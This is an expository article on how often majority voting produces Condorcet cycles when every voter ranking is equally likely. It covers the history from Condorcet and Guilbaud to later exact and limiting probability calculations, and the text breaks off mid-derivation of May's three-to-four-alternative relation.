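# How often majority voting produces cycles when every ranking is equally likely

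## Majority cycles and the impartial culture model

Condorcet's paradox is that majority voting can fail to rank three or more alternatives, such as candidates or bills, even when every voter has ranked them. Voters compare the alternatives two at a time, and the one that more than half of them prefer wins each comparison. With two alternatives and an odd number of voters, this always produces a winner. With three, one majority may prefer A to B, another B to C, and another C to A, forming a cycle in which every alternative loses to one of the others. Since the 1950s, mathematicians, economists and political scientists have tried to work out how often to expect such cycles. The most studied version of the question assumes that each voter is equally likely to hold any of the possible rankings. Under that assumption, the probability of a cycle with three alternatives and a very large electorate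 is 8.77 per cent.

Three voters are enough to produce a cycle. Suppose their rankings, from best to worst, are ABC, BCA and CAB. The first and third voters prefer A to B, the first and second prefer B to C, and the second and third prefer C to A. Whichever alternative the group adopts, two of the three voters prefer the same other alternative. Voting in stages produces a winner, but the cycle remains. If A meets B and the winner meets C, then C wins. If B meets C first, A wins, and if A meets C first, B wins. The alternative that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes determines the outcome.

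The Marquis de Condorcet described such a "contradictory system" in 1785, in a treatise on probability and majority decisions, and tried to judge how likely it was. His work then fell into obscurity. McLean (2019), in *Voting*, recounts that Charles Dodgson, the Oxford mathematician who wrote as Lewis Carroll, rediscovered the phenomenon and in 1876 named it a "cycle", apparently without having read Condorcet. Duncan Black and Kenneth Arrow brought the subject into modern economics around 1950.

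Condorcet's example, which Gehrlein and Lepelley (2010) reproduce in *The Value of Research Based on Simple Assumptions about Voters' Preferences*, has 60 voters: 23 hold ABC, 2 hold BAC, 17 hold BCA, 10 hold CAB and 8 hold CBA. A beats B by 33 to 27, B beats C by 42 to 18, and C beats A by 35 to 25. A cycle therefore does not require the symmetry of the three-voter case, since here more voters hold ABC than any other ranking and B's majority over C is large.

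### The terms

Let n be the number of voters and m the number of alternatives. *On likelihood of a Condorcet winner for uniformly random and independent voter preferences* (Pittel, 2025) and several other papers swap these letters, so their formulas need converting before they are compared with others. Each voter has a strict ranking of all m alternatives, without ties, and votes according to it in every comparison.

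A profile specifies each voter's ranking. If a voter with ABC and a voter with BCA exchange rankings, the profile changes but the vote totals do not. With m alternatives and n voters, there are m! possible rankings and (m!)ⁿ possible profiles. A Condorcet winner is an alternative that beats every other alternative head-to-head, meaning that more than half of the voters prefer it. There can be at most one, since two would have to beat each other.

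Impartial culture is the model in which each of n voters independently holds each of the m! strict rankings of m candidates with probability 1/m!. All (m!)ⁿ profiles are then equally likely, so the probability of an event is also the proportion of profiles in which it occurs. *Condorcet Proportions and Kelly's Conjectures* (Fishburn, Gehrlein and Maskin, 1979) uses both interpretations, counting profiles in one proof and reasoning about random voters in the next. P(m, n) is the probability that a Condorcet winner exists, and 1 − P(m, n) is the paradox probability.

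A diagram can show the majority results, with a point for each alternative and an arrow from the majority's choice to the loser in each pair. This diagram is called a tournament, after competitions in which every player meets every other once. A Condorcet winner is a point whose arrows all lead away from it, and a cycle is a path that follows the arrows back to its starting point.

### Two events under one name

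Writers use "the paradox" for two different events, so published figures can seem to contradict each other. Gehrlein (1983), in *Condorcet's Paradox*, distinguishes the no-winner form, in which no Condorcet winner exists, from the majority cycle form, in which there is a cycle somewhere among the alternatives.

When n is odd and there is no Condorcet winner, there must be a majority cycle. Every alternative loses to some other, so we can start at any alternative and repeatedly move to one that beats the current one. Because there are finitely many alternatives, we must eventually return to one we have already visited, and the alternatives from the first visit to the second form a cycle.

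With four or more alternatives, there can be a Condorcet winner even when majority preferences contain a cycle. In Gehrlein's example, three voters have the rankings ABCD, ACDB and ADBC. All three rank A first, so A is the Condorcet winner, but B beats C, C beats D and D beats B, each by two to one. The cycle doesn't matter when filling a single post, but it does when a full ranking is needed, for example to fill three posts.

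With three alternatives, a majority cycle exists exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. A cycle needs at least three members, so it must include all three alternatives, and each of them loses to another, which leaves no Condorcet winner. The distinction therefore rarely mattered in the early literature, which dealt mostly with three alternatives.

A tournament on m alternatives has m(m−1)/2 pairs, and the arrow between each pair can point either way, so there are 2 to the power m(m−1)/2 possible tournaments. Only m! of them have no cycles and so rank all the alternatives, as Tsetlin, Regenwetter and Grofman (2003) note in *The impartial culture maximizes the probability of majority cycles*. That is 6 out of 8 for m = 3 and 24 out of 64 for m = 4. The 64 tournaments divide as follows.

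| Majority relation on four alternatives | Number of tournaments | Condorcet winner? | Cycle? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete ranking | 24 | Yes | No |
| Winner above a three-way cycle | 8 | Yes | Yes |
| Three-way cycle above a loser | 8 | No | Yes |
| Cycle through all four | 24 | No | Yes |

For ten alternatives there are about 35 trillion tournaments, of which only 3.6 million are rankings. These counts don't give the probability of a cycle, because impartial culture makes all voter rankings equally likely but not all the resulting tournaments. The difference is already large with three alternatives, the smallest case in which a cycle can occur.

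### The smallest case

With three voters and three alternatives, each voter has 6 possible rankings, so there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles. Of these, 12 are cyclic, so when every ranking is equally likely, the probability of a majority cycle is 12/216, or about 5.6%.

In the first cycle, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Each result needs at least two of the three votes, so the voters must cast at least six votes in the direction of the cycle. No voter can cast more than two such votes, because preferring A to B, B to C and C to A is not a ranking. The three voters can therefore cast at most six, so each must cast exactly two, and every comparison must end two to one.

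Only ABC, BCA and CAB agree with this cycle in two of its three comparisons. ABC differs on C over A, BCA on A over B, and CAB on B over C. If two voters shared one of these rankings, both would vote against the cycle in the same comparison, and the cycle would break there. Each voter must therefore hold a different one of the three rankings, which can happen in 3! = 6 ways. The opposite cycle, in which B beats A, C beats B and A beats C, arises in the same way from ACB, CBA and BAC, which gives another 6 profiles. So 12 of the 216 profiles are cyclic. The paradox probability is 12/216 = 1/18, or 5.56 per cent, and P(3, 3) = 17/18.

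Under impartial culture, each pairwise comparison taken alone is a fair coin toss, since half of the six rankings of three alternatives have A above B. But the tosses are linked, because one ranking settles all three comparisons. Of the three rankings with A above B (ABC, ACB and CAB), two also have A above C, so a voter who prefers A to one rival probably prefers it to the other too. Individual voters are never cyclic, and a good part of this consistency survives when their votes are added up. Cycles are therefore less common than they would be if voters tossed a separate coin for every pair. In that case the eight possible tournaments would be equally likely, and the two cyclic ones would occur 25 per cent of the time. The later calculations measure how much of the consistency survives as n and m change.

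Listing every profile soon becomes impractical. Five voters and five alternatives already give 120⁵ profiles, nearly 25 billion, and larger cases require formulas.

Nearly all of those formulas assume an odd number of voters. Since rankings are strict, an odd number of voters can't split evenly between two alternatives, so every pair has a winner and the majority results form a tournament. An even number of voters can tie. For example, if two voters have the rankings ABC and BAC, A and B tie, and there is neither a Condorcet winner nor a cycle. An author who allows even n therefore has to decide whether a tie counts as a win. Fishburn and colleagues, for instance, let an alternative qualify if it beats or ties every other. For odd n, their definition and the strict one agree on every profile.

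### Why a uniform model

Tsetlin and colleagues describe impartial culture as the most widely used distribution in work on majority cycles, but also as widely acknowledged to be unrealistic. Researchers adopted it partly because it leaves them no probabilities to choose. A general model needs a probability for each ranking, which means 5 free numbers for three alternatives, 23 for four and 119 for five. Impartial culture sets every probability to 1/m!, where m is the number of alternatives, so the chance of a cycle depends only on m and the number of voters, n. The model became a common baseline because researchers who choose the same m and n should get the same figure, whether they use algebra, enumeration or simulation.

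Symmetry simplifies the calculation itself. No alternative has any advantage over another, so each is equally likely to be the Condorcet winner, and there can only be one. Hence

P(m, n) = m × Pr(A beats every other alternative).

One can consider only A's contests with its m − 1 rivals and ignore how the rivals fare against one another. In the three-voter case, A wins in 68 of the 216 profiles. The same is true of each of the other two alternatives, so 3 × 68 = 204 profiles are not cyclic.

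Gehrlein and Lepelley add a conceptual reason for assuming impartial culture. Suppose that a voter picked at random has a 51 per cent chance of preferring A to B. By the law of large numbers, a majority of a large enough electorate will almost certainly prefer A to B. If every pair of alternatives is unbalanced in this way, the researcher's choice of probabilities determines whether there is a cycle. A model in which every pair is balanced forces neither a winner nor a cycle. Impartial culture is one such model. Another is a population divided evenly between the rankings ABC and CBA, but there B is always in the middle. Impartial culture also makes every alternative equally likely to occupy every position, which is why Gehrlein and Lepelley call it the "purest" assumption.

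When every ranking is equally likely, majority margins tend to be narrow, which makes cycles more likely. Gehrlein and Lepelley defend the model on this basis, arguing that if it exaggerates the risk of a cycle and still gives a small probability, cycles should be even rarer in practice. The inference is sensible, but a large electorate drawn from a population whose preferences are already cyclic will reproduce the cycle. Gehrlein and Lepelley also write that the figures were never intended as estimates for any actual election, and they called the empirical finding that real voters do not fit the model "extraordinarily unsurprising".

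### Three limits

Exact values of P(m, n) are known for small m and n, but much of the historical work concerns what happens as m, n, or both become large.

With one or two alternatives and odd n, there is always a Condorcet winner. Sauermann (2022) notes in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner among a large number of alternatives* that for any fixed m of three or more, P(m, n) approaches a limit, P(m, ∞), strictly between 0 and 1 as the number of voters grows. Adding voters therefore neither eliminates the paradox under impartial culture nor makes it certain.

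If the number of voters is instead fixed at three or a larger odd number, P(m, n) falls to zero as the number of alternatives grows. For a committee of three with a long enough list, every alternative will almost surely lose to some other in a majority vote. Pittel's paper is one of the recent ones to give the rate at which P(m, n) falls.

Both numbers can also grow, for instance if one takes the limiting values P(m, ∞) and then lets m increase. Extending the fixed-committee results to this case requires a separate proof, because a rate that holds for every fixed n may contain a constant that depends on n, and that constant may not stay bounded as n goes to infinity.

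## The limit for a very large electorate, 1952 to 1968

The figure of 8.77 per cent comes from a footnote in Georges-Théodule Guilbaud's 1952 essay *Theories of the General Interest, and the Logical Problem of Aggregation*. The essay discusses thinkers from Rousseau and Condorcet to Kenneth Arrow, whose book on collective choice had appeared the year before. Guilbaud was a mathematician and one of two assistant heads of an economics institute in Paris. According to Monjardet's *Liminary on Guilbaud's 1952 paper*, Arrow lectured at the institute in June 1952, and the journal *Économie appliquée* printed his lecture and Guilbaud's essay in the same issue.

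Guilbaud wanted to know whether cyclic majorities, which he named the "Condorcet effect", were exceptional. He thought that records of real assemblies could supply only isolated examples and no reliable frequency, so he counted all the possible cases instead. With three alternatives, the cyclic share was 5.6 per cent for three voters, 7.0 for five, 7.8 for nine and 8.4 for twenty-five. For a very large number of voters the percentage approaches a limit just under 9, and the footnote gives its value:

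1 − (3/π) arccos(1/√3) = 0.0877…

Guilbaud wrote only that one computes this "by the usual means". Monjardet calls the explanation "rather puzzling", and adds that English-speaking authors cited the 83-page paper mainly for this one formula. Later authors usually give the probability that a Condorcet winner exists, and they write it with an arcsine. In Gehrlein's version,

P(3, ∞) = 3/4 + (3/2π) arcsin(1/3) = 0.91226.

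The two expressions add up to 1, although that is not obvious from looking at them.

Guilbaud used the figure as a null hypothesis rather than a forecast, so his reasoning doesn't depend on voters actually choosing their rankings at random. He argued that if cycles turned up much more often than one time in ten over a long run of observations, it would be reasonable to look for a specific cause that was setting the voters' opinions against one another. By the same reasoning, a long run with almost no cycles would also need explaining.

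### Simulated committees

Guilbaud's formula covered only three alternatives, and he had published no proof. In the 1960s several researchers used computers to estimate the probability for other cases. The earliest simulations that Gehrlein lists are by the economists Colin Campbell and Gordon Tullock, in 1965, and by David Klahr of the Carnegie Institute of Technology, in 1966. In a simulation, a program draws a random ranking for each voter, compares the alternatives in pairs, and checks whether one beats all the others. It repeats this many times, and the proportion of runs without a winner estimates the paradox probability.

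In *A Computer Simulation of the Paradox of Voting*, Klahr (1966) simulated committees with an odd number of members, varying their size and the number of issues. He found that the paradox was less likely than a count of the possible majority outcomes would suggest (25 per cent for three issues). Klahr presented this result as a response to writers on politics and welfare economics, including Anthony Downs and Duncan Black, who he thought had tacitly assumed that because the paradox could happen, its probability was close to 1.

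Simulation was reasonable for testing that assumption but poorly suited to finding a limit. The standard error of an estimate from N simulated elections is √(p(1 − p)/N), where p is the true probability. With p near 0.088, reducing the standard error to a tenth of a percentage point takes about 80,000 elections. That much precision is necessary because going from 25 voters to an unlimited number raises the paradox probability by only a third of a percentage point. Sampling error is still a problem on modern computers. Caizergues, Durand and colleagues (2025), in *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates*, ran 10,000 random profiles for each size of electorate and put the error at the order of one percentage point.

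A simulation also produces one number for each pair of m and n. It can't show why the paradox probability for three alternatives settles near 9 per cent rather than 25, or what the probability would be for a number of alternatives that nobody has simulated.

### Margins in a large electorate

The political scientists Richard Niemi and Herbert Weisberg provided the explanation. In a letter to the *American Political Science Review*, they noted that Guilbaud's formula followed from a general solution in a paper they had written in October 1966 (Niemi and Weisberg 1967). They published that solution in *Behavioral Science* as *A mathematical solution for the probability of the paradox of voting* (Niemi and Weisberg 1968). The article just before it in the journal, by Garman and Kamien, is on the same calculation.

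In the contest between A and B, each voter who prefers A scores +1 and each voter who prefers B scores −1. The sum is A's margin, so A wins when it is positive. Under impartial culture each score has mean 0 and variance 1, and the voters are independent, so the sum of n scores has variance n and standard deviation √n. In an electorate of a million, the winning margin is typically of the order of 1,000 votes, or 0.1 per cent.

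The law of large numbers implies that A's share of the vote approaches one half, so the result depends on the small deviation from one half. The central limit theorem implies that the distribution of the margin divided by √n approaches the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For one contest, this only confirms that A has an even chance. To be the Condorcet winner, however, A must also beat C, and the two results are not independent.

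The six rankings show how strong the connection is.

| Ranking | Score for A against B | Score for A against C | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| ACB | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| BAC | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| CAB | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| BCA | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| CBA | −1 | −1 | +1 |

The two scores agree when A comes first or last, which has probability 2/3, and disagree when A is in the middle. Each score has mean 0 and variance 1, so their correlation is the average of their product, which is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3.

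The two margins have the same correlation. One voter's score against B is independent of another voter's score against C, so only the n products of scores from the same voter contribute to the covariance of the margins, which is n/3. Dividing each margin by √n leaves a correlation of 1/3, whatever the size of the electorate.

As n grows, the two scaled margins approach a pair of standard normal variables with correlation 1/3, by the multivariate central limit theorem. A is the Condorcet winner when both margins are positive, which corresponds to the upper right quadrant of a graph with the margins as axes. The equivalent region in higher dimensions is called an orthant, so statisticians call the probability that several jointly normal variables are all positive an orthant probability.

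In *Condorcet Winner Probabilities* (2005), Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari objected that neither of the 1968 papers had proved this step rigorously. Garman and Kamien mentioned the connection with normal probabilities in a footnote and gave expressions for three and four alternatives without details. Both papers relied on the fact that the numbers of voters holding each ranking become jointly normal, but the argument requires the margins to become jointly normal. This gap is easy to close, because each margin is obtained by adding and subtracting those numbers, and such combinations of jointly normal variables are also jointly normal. Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari instead applied the central limit theorem directly to the voters' scores.

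Their proof also covers an even number of voters, which Niemi and Weisberg had left out. For large even n, the probability of a tie between a given pair is at most about √(2/(πn)), which is 8 per cent for 100 voters and 0.8 per cent for 10,000. Because this probability falls to zero as n grows, odd and even electorates have the same limit. Caizergues and colleagues later showed that they approach it at different speeds.

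### From the correlation to 8.77 per cent

For two standard normal variables with correlation r, the probability that both are positive is

1/4 + arcsin(r)/(2π).

This is Sheppard's formula, and it has a short geometric proof. If U and V are independent standard normal variables, the point (U, V) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the origin. The variable rU + √(1 − r²)V is also standard normal and has correlation r with U. U is positive in the half-plane to the right of the vertical axis, and the other variable is positive in a half-plane rotated from it by arccos(r). The two half-planes overlap in a wedge of 180° − arccos(r), so the probability that both variables are positive is this angle divided by 360°. Since arccos(r) is 90° − arcsin(r), this probability equals Sheppard's expression.

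With no correlation, the wedge is a right angle and the probability is 1/4, the same as getting two heads in two coin tosses. With r = 1/3, arccos(r) is 70.53°, so the wedge is 180° − 70.53° = 109.47° wide, and the limiting probability that A is the Condorcet winner is 109.47/360 = 0.3041. The three-voter value, 68/216 or 0.3148, is already close to this limit.

B and C have the same chance as A, so the limit for all three together is

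P(3, ∞) = 3 × [1/4 + arcsin(1/3)/(2π)] = 3/4 + (3/2π) arcsin(1/3) = 0.91226.

To get Guilbaud's form, let θ = arccos(1/√3). The double-angle formula gives cos 2θ = 2 × (1/3) − 1 = −1/3, so 2θ is the angle whose cosine is −1/3. That angle is π/2 + arcsin(1/3), or 109.47°, the width of the wedge. Hence θ = π/4 + arcsin(1/3)/2, and multiplying by 3/π gives

(3/π) arccos(1/√3) = 3/4 + (3/2π) arcsin(1/3).

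Subtracting either side from 1 leaves 0.0877.

Guilbaud may have reached the number by a slightly different route. Elsewhere in his paper he breaks each ranking into answers to three questions: whether the voter prefers B to C, C to A, and A to B. He scores each answer +1 or −1 and adds up the scores for each question across all voters. A cycle occurs when the three totals have the same sign. For a single voter, any two of the scores agree in two of the six rankings, so their correlation is 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3. The orthant formula gives the probability that three normal variables with mean zero are all positive as 1/8 plus 1/(4π) times the sum of the arcsines of their correlations. With all three correlations equal to −1/3, this is 1/8 − (3/4π) arcsin(1/3), or 0.0439. That is the limiting probability of one cycle, and doubling it to include the opposite cycle gives 0.0877 again. Any probabilist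 in 1952 would have known the normal approximation, and it is a plausible meaning for "the usual means", although Guilbaud left no working to confirm it.

Either calculation explains Klahr's finding. The consistency of individual rankings raises the correlation between A's margins in its two contests from zero, the value for separate coin tosses, to 1/3. This widens the wedge from 90° to 109.47° and reduces the probability of a cycle by almost two thirds. Adding voters does not weaken the effect, because this correlation is the same for every n.

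### More than three alternatives

Niemi and Weisberg's solution applies to any number of alternatives. Suppose that A faces m − 1 rivals, and pick any two of them. If we delete all the other alternatives from every ranking, the three that remain are equally likely to appear in each of their six orders. The calculation for B and C therefore holds for any pair of rivals, and A's scaled margins all have correlation 1/3 with one another. In a large electorate they approach m − 1 standard normal variables with that common correlation, so

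P(m, ∞) = m × Pr(m − 1 standard normal variables with pairwise correlation 1/3 are all positive).

As with a finite electorate, multiplying by m works because there is at most one Condorcet winner. It would not work for every definition of a winner. Caizergues and colleagues consider candidates who need a fraction of the vote other than one half against each rival. If the requirement were 40 per cent, for example, A and B could both meet it in the contest between them, and adding their probabilities would count some profiles twice.

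For four alternatives we need the probability that three normal variables are all positive. This follows from the two-variable case. Let q₂ be the probability that a given two of them are positive, and q₃ the probability that all three are. By symmetry, q₃ is also the probability that none of them is positive. Inclusion and exclusion gives that second probability as 1 − 3/2 + 3q₂ − q₃. Setting it equal to q₃ gives q₃ = (3/2)q₂ − 1/4. Since P(3, ∞) = 3q₂ and P(4, ∞) = 4q₃,

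P(4, ∞) = 2P(3, ∞) − 1 = 1/2 + (3/π) arcsin(1/3) = 0.8245.

Adding a fourth alternative to a large electorate therefore exactly doubles the paradox probability, from 8.77 to 17.55 per cent. The same argument works whenever the number of rivals is odd, so the limit for any even m follows from the limits for smaller odd m. For six alternatives, P(6, ∞) = 3 − 5P(3, ∞) + 3P(5, ∞).

Five alternatives need something new, because no elementary formula gives the probability that four such normal variables are all positive. William Gehrlein and Peter Fishburn published expressions for m = 5 and m = 6 in 1978, both containing the same integral. Let

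I = ∫ arcsin(x/(1 + 2x)) / √(1 − x²) dx, from x = 0 to x = 1/3,

which is about 0.0402. Then, in the form that Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari give,

P(5, ∞) = (5/16) × [1 + (12/π) arcsin(1/3) + (24/π²) I] = 0.7487

P(6, ∞) = (3/16) × [1 + (20/π) arcsin(1/3) + (120/π²) I] = 0.6848.

Seven alternatives require a double integral as well, and this approach soon becomes unwieldy.

A different way of writing the orthant probability needs only one integral for every m. Let W and V₁, V₂, …, Vₘ₋₁ be independent standard normal variables, and let

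Zⱼ = √(1/3) W + √(2/3) Vⱼ.

Each Zⱼ has variance 1/3 + 2/3 = 1. Any two of them have only W in common, so their correlation is 1/3, and the Zⱼ have the same joint distribution as A's limiting margins. W can be interpreted as A's general standing with the electorate, which affects all of A's contests, while Vⱼ affects only the contest with rival j.

Once W is fixed, the contests are independent. A wins each of them with probability Φ(W/√2), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The probability of winning all of them is this number raised to the power m − 1. Averaging over W, with t = W/√2, gives

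P(m, ∞) = (m/√π) ∫ Φ(t)ᵐ⁻¹ e^(−t²) dt, over all real t.

With eleven alternatives, A has ten rivals. If A's standing is average (W = 0), A wins each contest with probability 0.5 and beats all ten about once in 1,000 times. If A's standing is two standard deviations above average, A wins each contest with probability 0.92 and beats all ten about 44 per cent of the time. When there are many alternatives, Condorcet winners are therefore mostly those with unusually high standing, even though all alternatives have equal chances before the voters' rankings are drawn.

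The statistician Harold Ruben had worked with the integral in 1954, before it was used in voting theory, in a study of the ranked values in samples from a normal distribution. He had also calculated the orthant probabilities for correlation 1/3 with up to 49 variables. Caizergues and colleagues credit Niemi and Weisberg with implicitly connecting the integral to voting, and Robert May with making the connection explicit in 1971. Gehrlein multiplied Ruben's probabilities by m to obtain the limits for odd m.

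The next table gives the limit for several values of m. The last column gives the probability of a Condorcet winner if the majority result for each pair were an independent coin toss. A would then beat all its rivals with probability 1/2ᵐ⁻¹, so the probability of a winner would be m/2ᵐ⁻¹.

| Alternatives (m) | Condorcet winner, P(m, ∞) | Paradox probability | Condorcet winner with separate coin tosses |
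|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.912 | 0.088 | 0.750 |
| 4 | 0.825 | 0.175 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.749 | 0.251 | 0.313 |
| 6 | 0.685 | 0.315 | 0.188 |
| 7 | 0.631 | 0.369 | 0.109 |
| 9 | 0.545 | 0.455 | 0.035 |
| 11 | 0.481 | 0.519 | 0.011 |
| 15 | 0.391 | 0.609 | 0.001 |
| 25 | 0.270 | 0.730 | below 0.001 |

A large electorate is slightly more likely than not to have a Condorcet winner with nine alternatives, and slightly less likely than not with eleven. May proved in 1971 that the probability continues to fall towards zero as alternatives are added. It falls much more slowly than it would if a separate coin toss decided each pairwise contest. With 25 alternatives, more than a quarter of large electorates still have a Condorcet winner, compared with fewer than two in a million under coin tosses.

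Klahr was right that the paradox is far from certain when there are few alternatives, but Niemi and Weisberg, using the same assumption of equally likely rankings, stressed the "nontrivial probability of the paradox with a moderate number of alternatives". In a very large electorate, the probability exceeds one in three with seven alternatives. The number of alternatives matters much more than the number of voters. With three alternatives, going from three voters to an unlimited electorate raises the probability by about three percentage points, while adding a fourth alternative with an unlimited electorate raises it by almost nine.

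## Exact probabilities for small electorates, 1966 to 1979

The probabilities for a very large electorate only approximate those for a committee of five. Exact probabilities can be found by checking all (m!)ⁿ profiles, but this is rarely practical. With three alternatives and 25 voters there are 6²⁵ profiles, or about 28 billion billion, and a computer checking a billion profiles a second would need about 900 years.

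Most of that work would be repetition, because the majority results depend only on how many voters hold each ranking. Suppose that n₁ of the n voters hold ABC, n₂ hold ACB, and so on through the six rankings. The number of matching profiles is the multinomial coefficient n!/(n₁! n₂! n₃! n₄! n₅! n₆!), which counts the ways to assign the rankings to individual voters. One can therefore check each set of six totals once and weight the result by this coefficient. For 25 voters there are only 142,506 sets of totals.

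Garman and Kamien calculated paradox probabilities in 1968 for small electorates with an odd number of voters and a few alternatives. DeMeyer and Plott presented *The Probability of a Cyclical Majority* to the Econometric Society in 1966, submitted it in April 1967 and published it in March 1970. They noted that two other papers had by then independently treated the material in one section of their paper. According to Gehrlein, K. E. Sevcik had used a computer by 1969 to find exact values for up to seven alternatives and seven voters.

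Counting by ranking, like listing profiles, soon produces too many cases. Four alternatives have 24 rankings, and 25 voters can divide among them in about 31 trillion ways. Going further requires combining rankings into larger groups.

### Sorting voters by where they place A

Gehrlein and Fishburn (1976), in *The probability of the paradox of voting*, found a formula short enough to evaluate for dozens of voters. P(3, n) is three times the probability that A is the Condorcet winner, so the only things that matter in a voter's ranking are whether A is above B and whether A is above C. The six rankings therefore fall into four groups.

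| Number of voters | Position of A | Rankings | Probability | A over B? | A over C? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a₁ | Last | BCA, CBA | 1/3 | No | No |
| a₂ | Second, behind C | CAB | 1/6 | Yes | No |
| a₃ | Second, behind B | BAC | 1/6 | No | Yes |
| a₄ | First | ABC, ACB | 1/3 | Yes | Yes |

Of the n voters, a₁ + a₂ prefer C to A and a₁ + a₃ prefer B to A. When n is odd, A is the Condorcet winner if and only if neither sum exceeds (n − 1)/2.

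The probability of a particular set of group sizes is the multinomial coefficient times (1/3) to the power a₁ + a₄ times (1/6) to the power a₂ + a₃. Since 1/6 is half of 1/3, this product equals 3⁻ⁿ × 2^(−a₂−a₃). Multiplying by three for the three alternatives gives

P(3, n) = 3^(1−n) Σ n!/(a₁! a₂! a₃! a₄!) × 2^(−a₂−a₃),

where the sum runs over all group sizes that add up to n and have both a₁ + a₂ and a₁ + a₃ at most (n − 1)/2.

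With three voters, both sums can be at most 1, which leaves five cases.

| a₁ | a₂ | a₃ | a₄ | Term in the sum | Profiles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.5 | 12 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 12 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 12 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 24 |

The terms add up to 8.5, so P(3, 3) = 8.5/9 = 17/18. The last column adds up to 68, the number of profiles out of 216 in which A wins. For five voters, the 14 terms add up to 75.375, and dividing by 3⁴ gives P(3, 5) = 67/72.

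For n voters, the sum has (n + 1)(n + 2)(n + 3)/24 terms. With 25 voters, this means 819 terms instead of 142,506 sets of totals. Gehrlein and Fishburn stopped at 49 voters, which takes 5,525 terms. Their own version also allows the six rankings to have unequal probabilities. It then needs a separate sum for each alternative, because A, B and C no longer have the same chance of winning.

The grouping works for any number of alternatives. Voters are grouped by the set of rivals they rank above A, and m − 1 rivals have 2ᵐ⁻¹ possible sets. A voter ranks exactly a given set of s rivals above A with probability s!(m − 1 − s)!/m!, because those s rivals can be ordered in s! ways and the others in (m − 1 − s)! ways. Four alternatives need eight groups, five need 16 and ten need 512, so the method works well with many voters but badly with many alternatives.

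### Three voters and any number of alternatives

For a very small committee with a long list of alternatives, it is better to organise the count by ballot. With three voters, a rival beats A if at least two of them rank it above A. So A is the Condorcet winner exactly when no rival is above A on more than one ballot. This means that if we list the set of rivals above A on each ballot, no two of the sets overlap.

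Let i, j and k be the sizes of these sets. The number of ways to choose them without overlap is (m − 1)!/[i! j! k! (m − 1 − i − j − k)!]. The first voter can then arrange the rivals above A in i! ways and those below in (m − 1 − i)! ways, and similarly for the other two. The factors i!, j! and k! cancel. Fishburn and colleagues used this count in their 1979 paper, together with an identity that adds up all the values of k at once. What remains is a double sum:

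P(m, 3) = (1/m!) Σ (m − 1 − i)! (m − 1 − j)! / [(m − 1 − i − j)! (i + j + 1)],

over all i and j from zero upwards with i + j at most m − 1. For m = 3 the six terms are 2, 1, 1, 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3. They add up to 17/3, and dividing by 3! gives 17/18 again. For five alternatives there are 1,728,000 profiles but only 15 terms, which give P(5, 3) = 21/25.

The double sum is easy to evaluate even for long lists, and Gehrlein and Fishburn published values for odd m up to 449. The five-voter case is much harder because a rival can stand above A on two ballots without beating it. The sets may therefore overlap in pairs, and the formula must account for every overlap. It has six nested sums with a seventh inside them, and Gehrlein and Fishburn evaluated it only up to 39 alternatives. They also found formulas of this type for seven and nine voters.

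Much later, Maassen and Bezembinder's *Generating random weak orders and the probability of a Condorcet winner* replaced the nested sums with an integral that a computer algebra program can evaluate exactly. They reported that this took seconds for up to six voters and about 20 alternatives. It becomes intractable beyond about ten voters. Their fractions agree with Garman and Kamien's where the two sets overlap.

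The next table gives P(m, n) for small odd electorates. The fractions come from Maassen and Bezembinder. The decimals for seven and nine voters come from Gehrlein's 1983 survey, except those for four and six alternatives, which come from the recursions below.

| Voters (n) | m = 3 | m = 4 | m = 5 | m = 6 | m = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17/18 = 0.944 | 8/9 = 0.889 | 21/25 = 0.840 | 359/450 = 0.798 | 0.761 |
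| 5 | 67/72 = 0.931 | 31/36 = 0.861 | 32019/40000 = 0.800 | 269513/360000 = 0.749 | 0.704 |
| 7 | 0.925 | 0.850 | 0.785 | 0.729 | 0.682 |
| 9 | 0.922 | 0.844 | 0.776 | 0.719 | 0.670 |

The number of voters matters more when there are more alternatives. Going from three voters to nine lowers the probability of a winner by 0.022 with three alternatives and by 0.091 with seven. Most of that drop occurs between three and five voters.

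Gehrlein compiled his own, larger table, using an approximation where no exact formula was practical. He and Fishburn had fitted this approximation to the known exact values, and it reproduces them to within half a per cent for fewer than 50 alternatives.

### May's relation between three and four alternatives

In the first two rows of the table, the paradox probability exactly doubles between three and four alternatives, from 1/18 to 1/9 and from 5/72 to 5/36. The limits for a very large electorate have the same property. Robert May stated in 1971, without proof, that it holds for every odd number of voters:

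P(4, n) = 2P(3, n) − 1.

Peter Fishburn published a short proof of the relation in 1973. One way to prove it is to count three-way cycles. For odd n, the majority results on four alternatives form one of four kinds of tournament. Leaving out each alternative in turn gives four sets of three, any of which may form a cycle.

| Kind of tournament | Probability | Three-way cycles | Kind after reversing every ranking |
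|---|---|---|---|
| Complete ranking | r | 0 | Complete ranking |
| Winner above a three-way cycle | w | 1 | Three-way cycle above a loser |
| Three-way cycle above a loser | l | 1 | Winner above a three-way cycle |
| Cycle through all four | c | 2 | Cycle through all four |

To check the two cycles in the last row, suppose that A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, and that A also beats C and B beats D. Then A, C and D form a cycle, and so do A, B and D, but the other two sets of three do not. Reversing the result between A and C, between B and D, or both changes which sets form cycles, but there are still two.

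Reversing every voter's ranking reverses every majority result, so a profile with a winner above a cycle becomes one with a loser below a cycle. Under impartial culture the reversed profile is as likely as the original, so w = l.

The expected number of three-way cycles is w + l + 2c, which equals 2(l + c) because w = l. The last two kinds of tournament are the ones without a Condorcet winner, so l + c is the paradox probability for four alternatives, and the expected number of three-way cycles is twice that probability.

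It is also possible to find the expected number by taking the sets of three separately. Delete D from every ranking, and the remaining rankings of A, B and C are again independent and equally likely. These three form a cycle with probability 1 − P(3, n), and so does each of the other three sets. The expected number is thus 4[1 − P(3, n)]. Setting the two results equal gives

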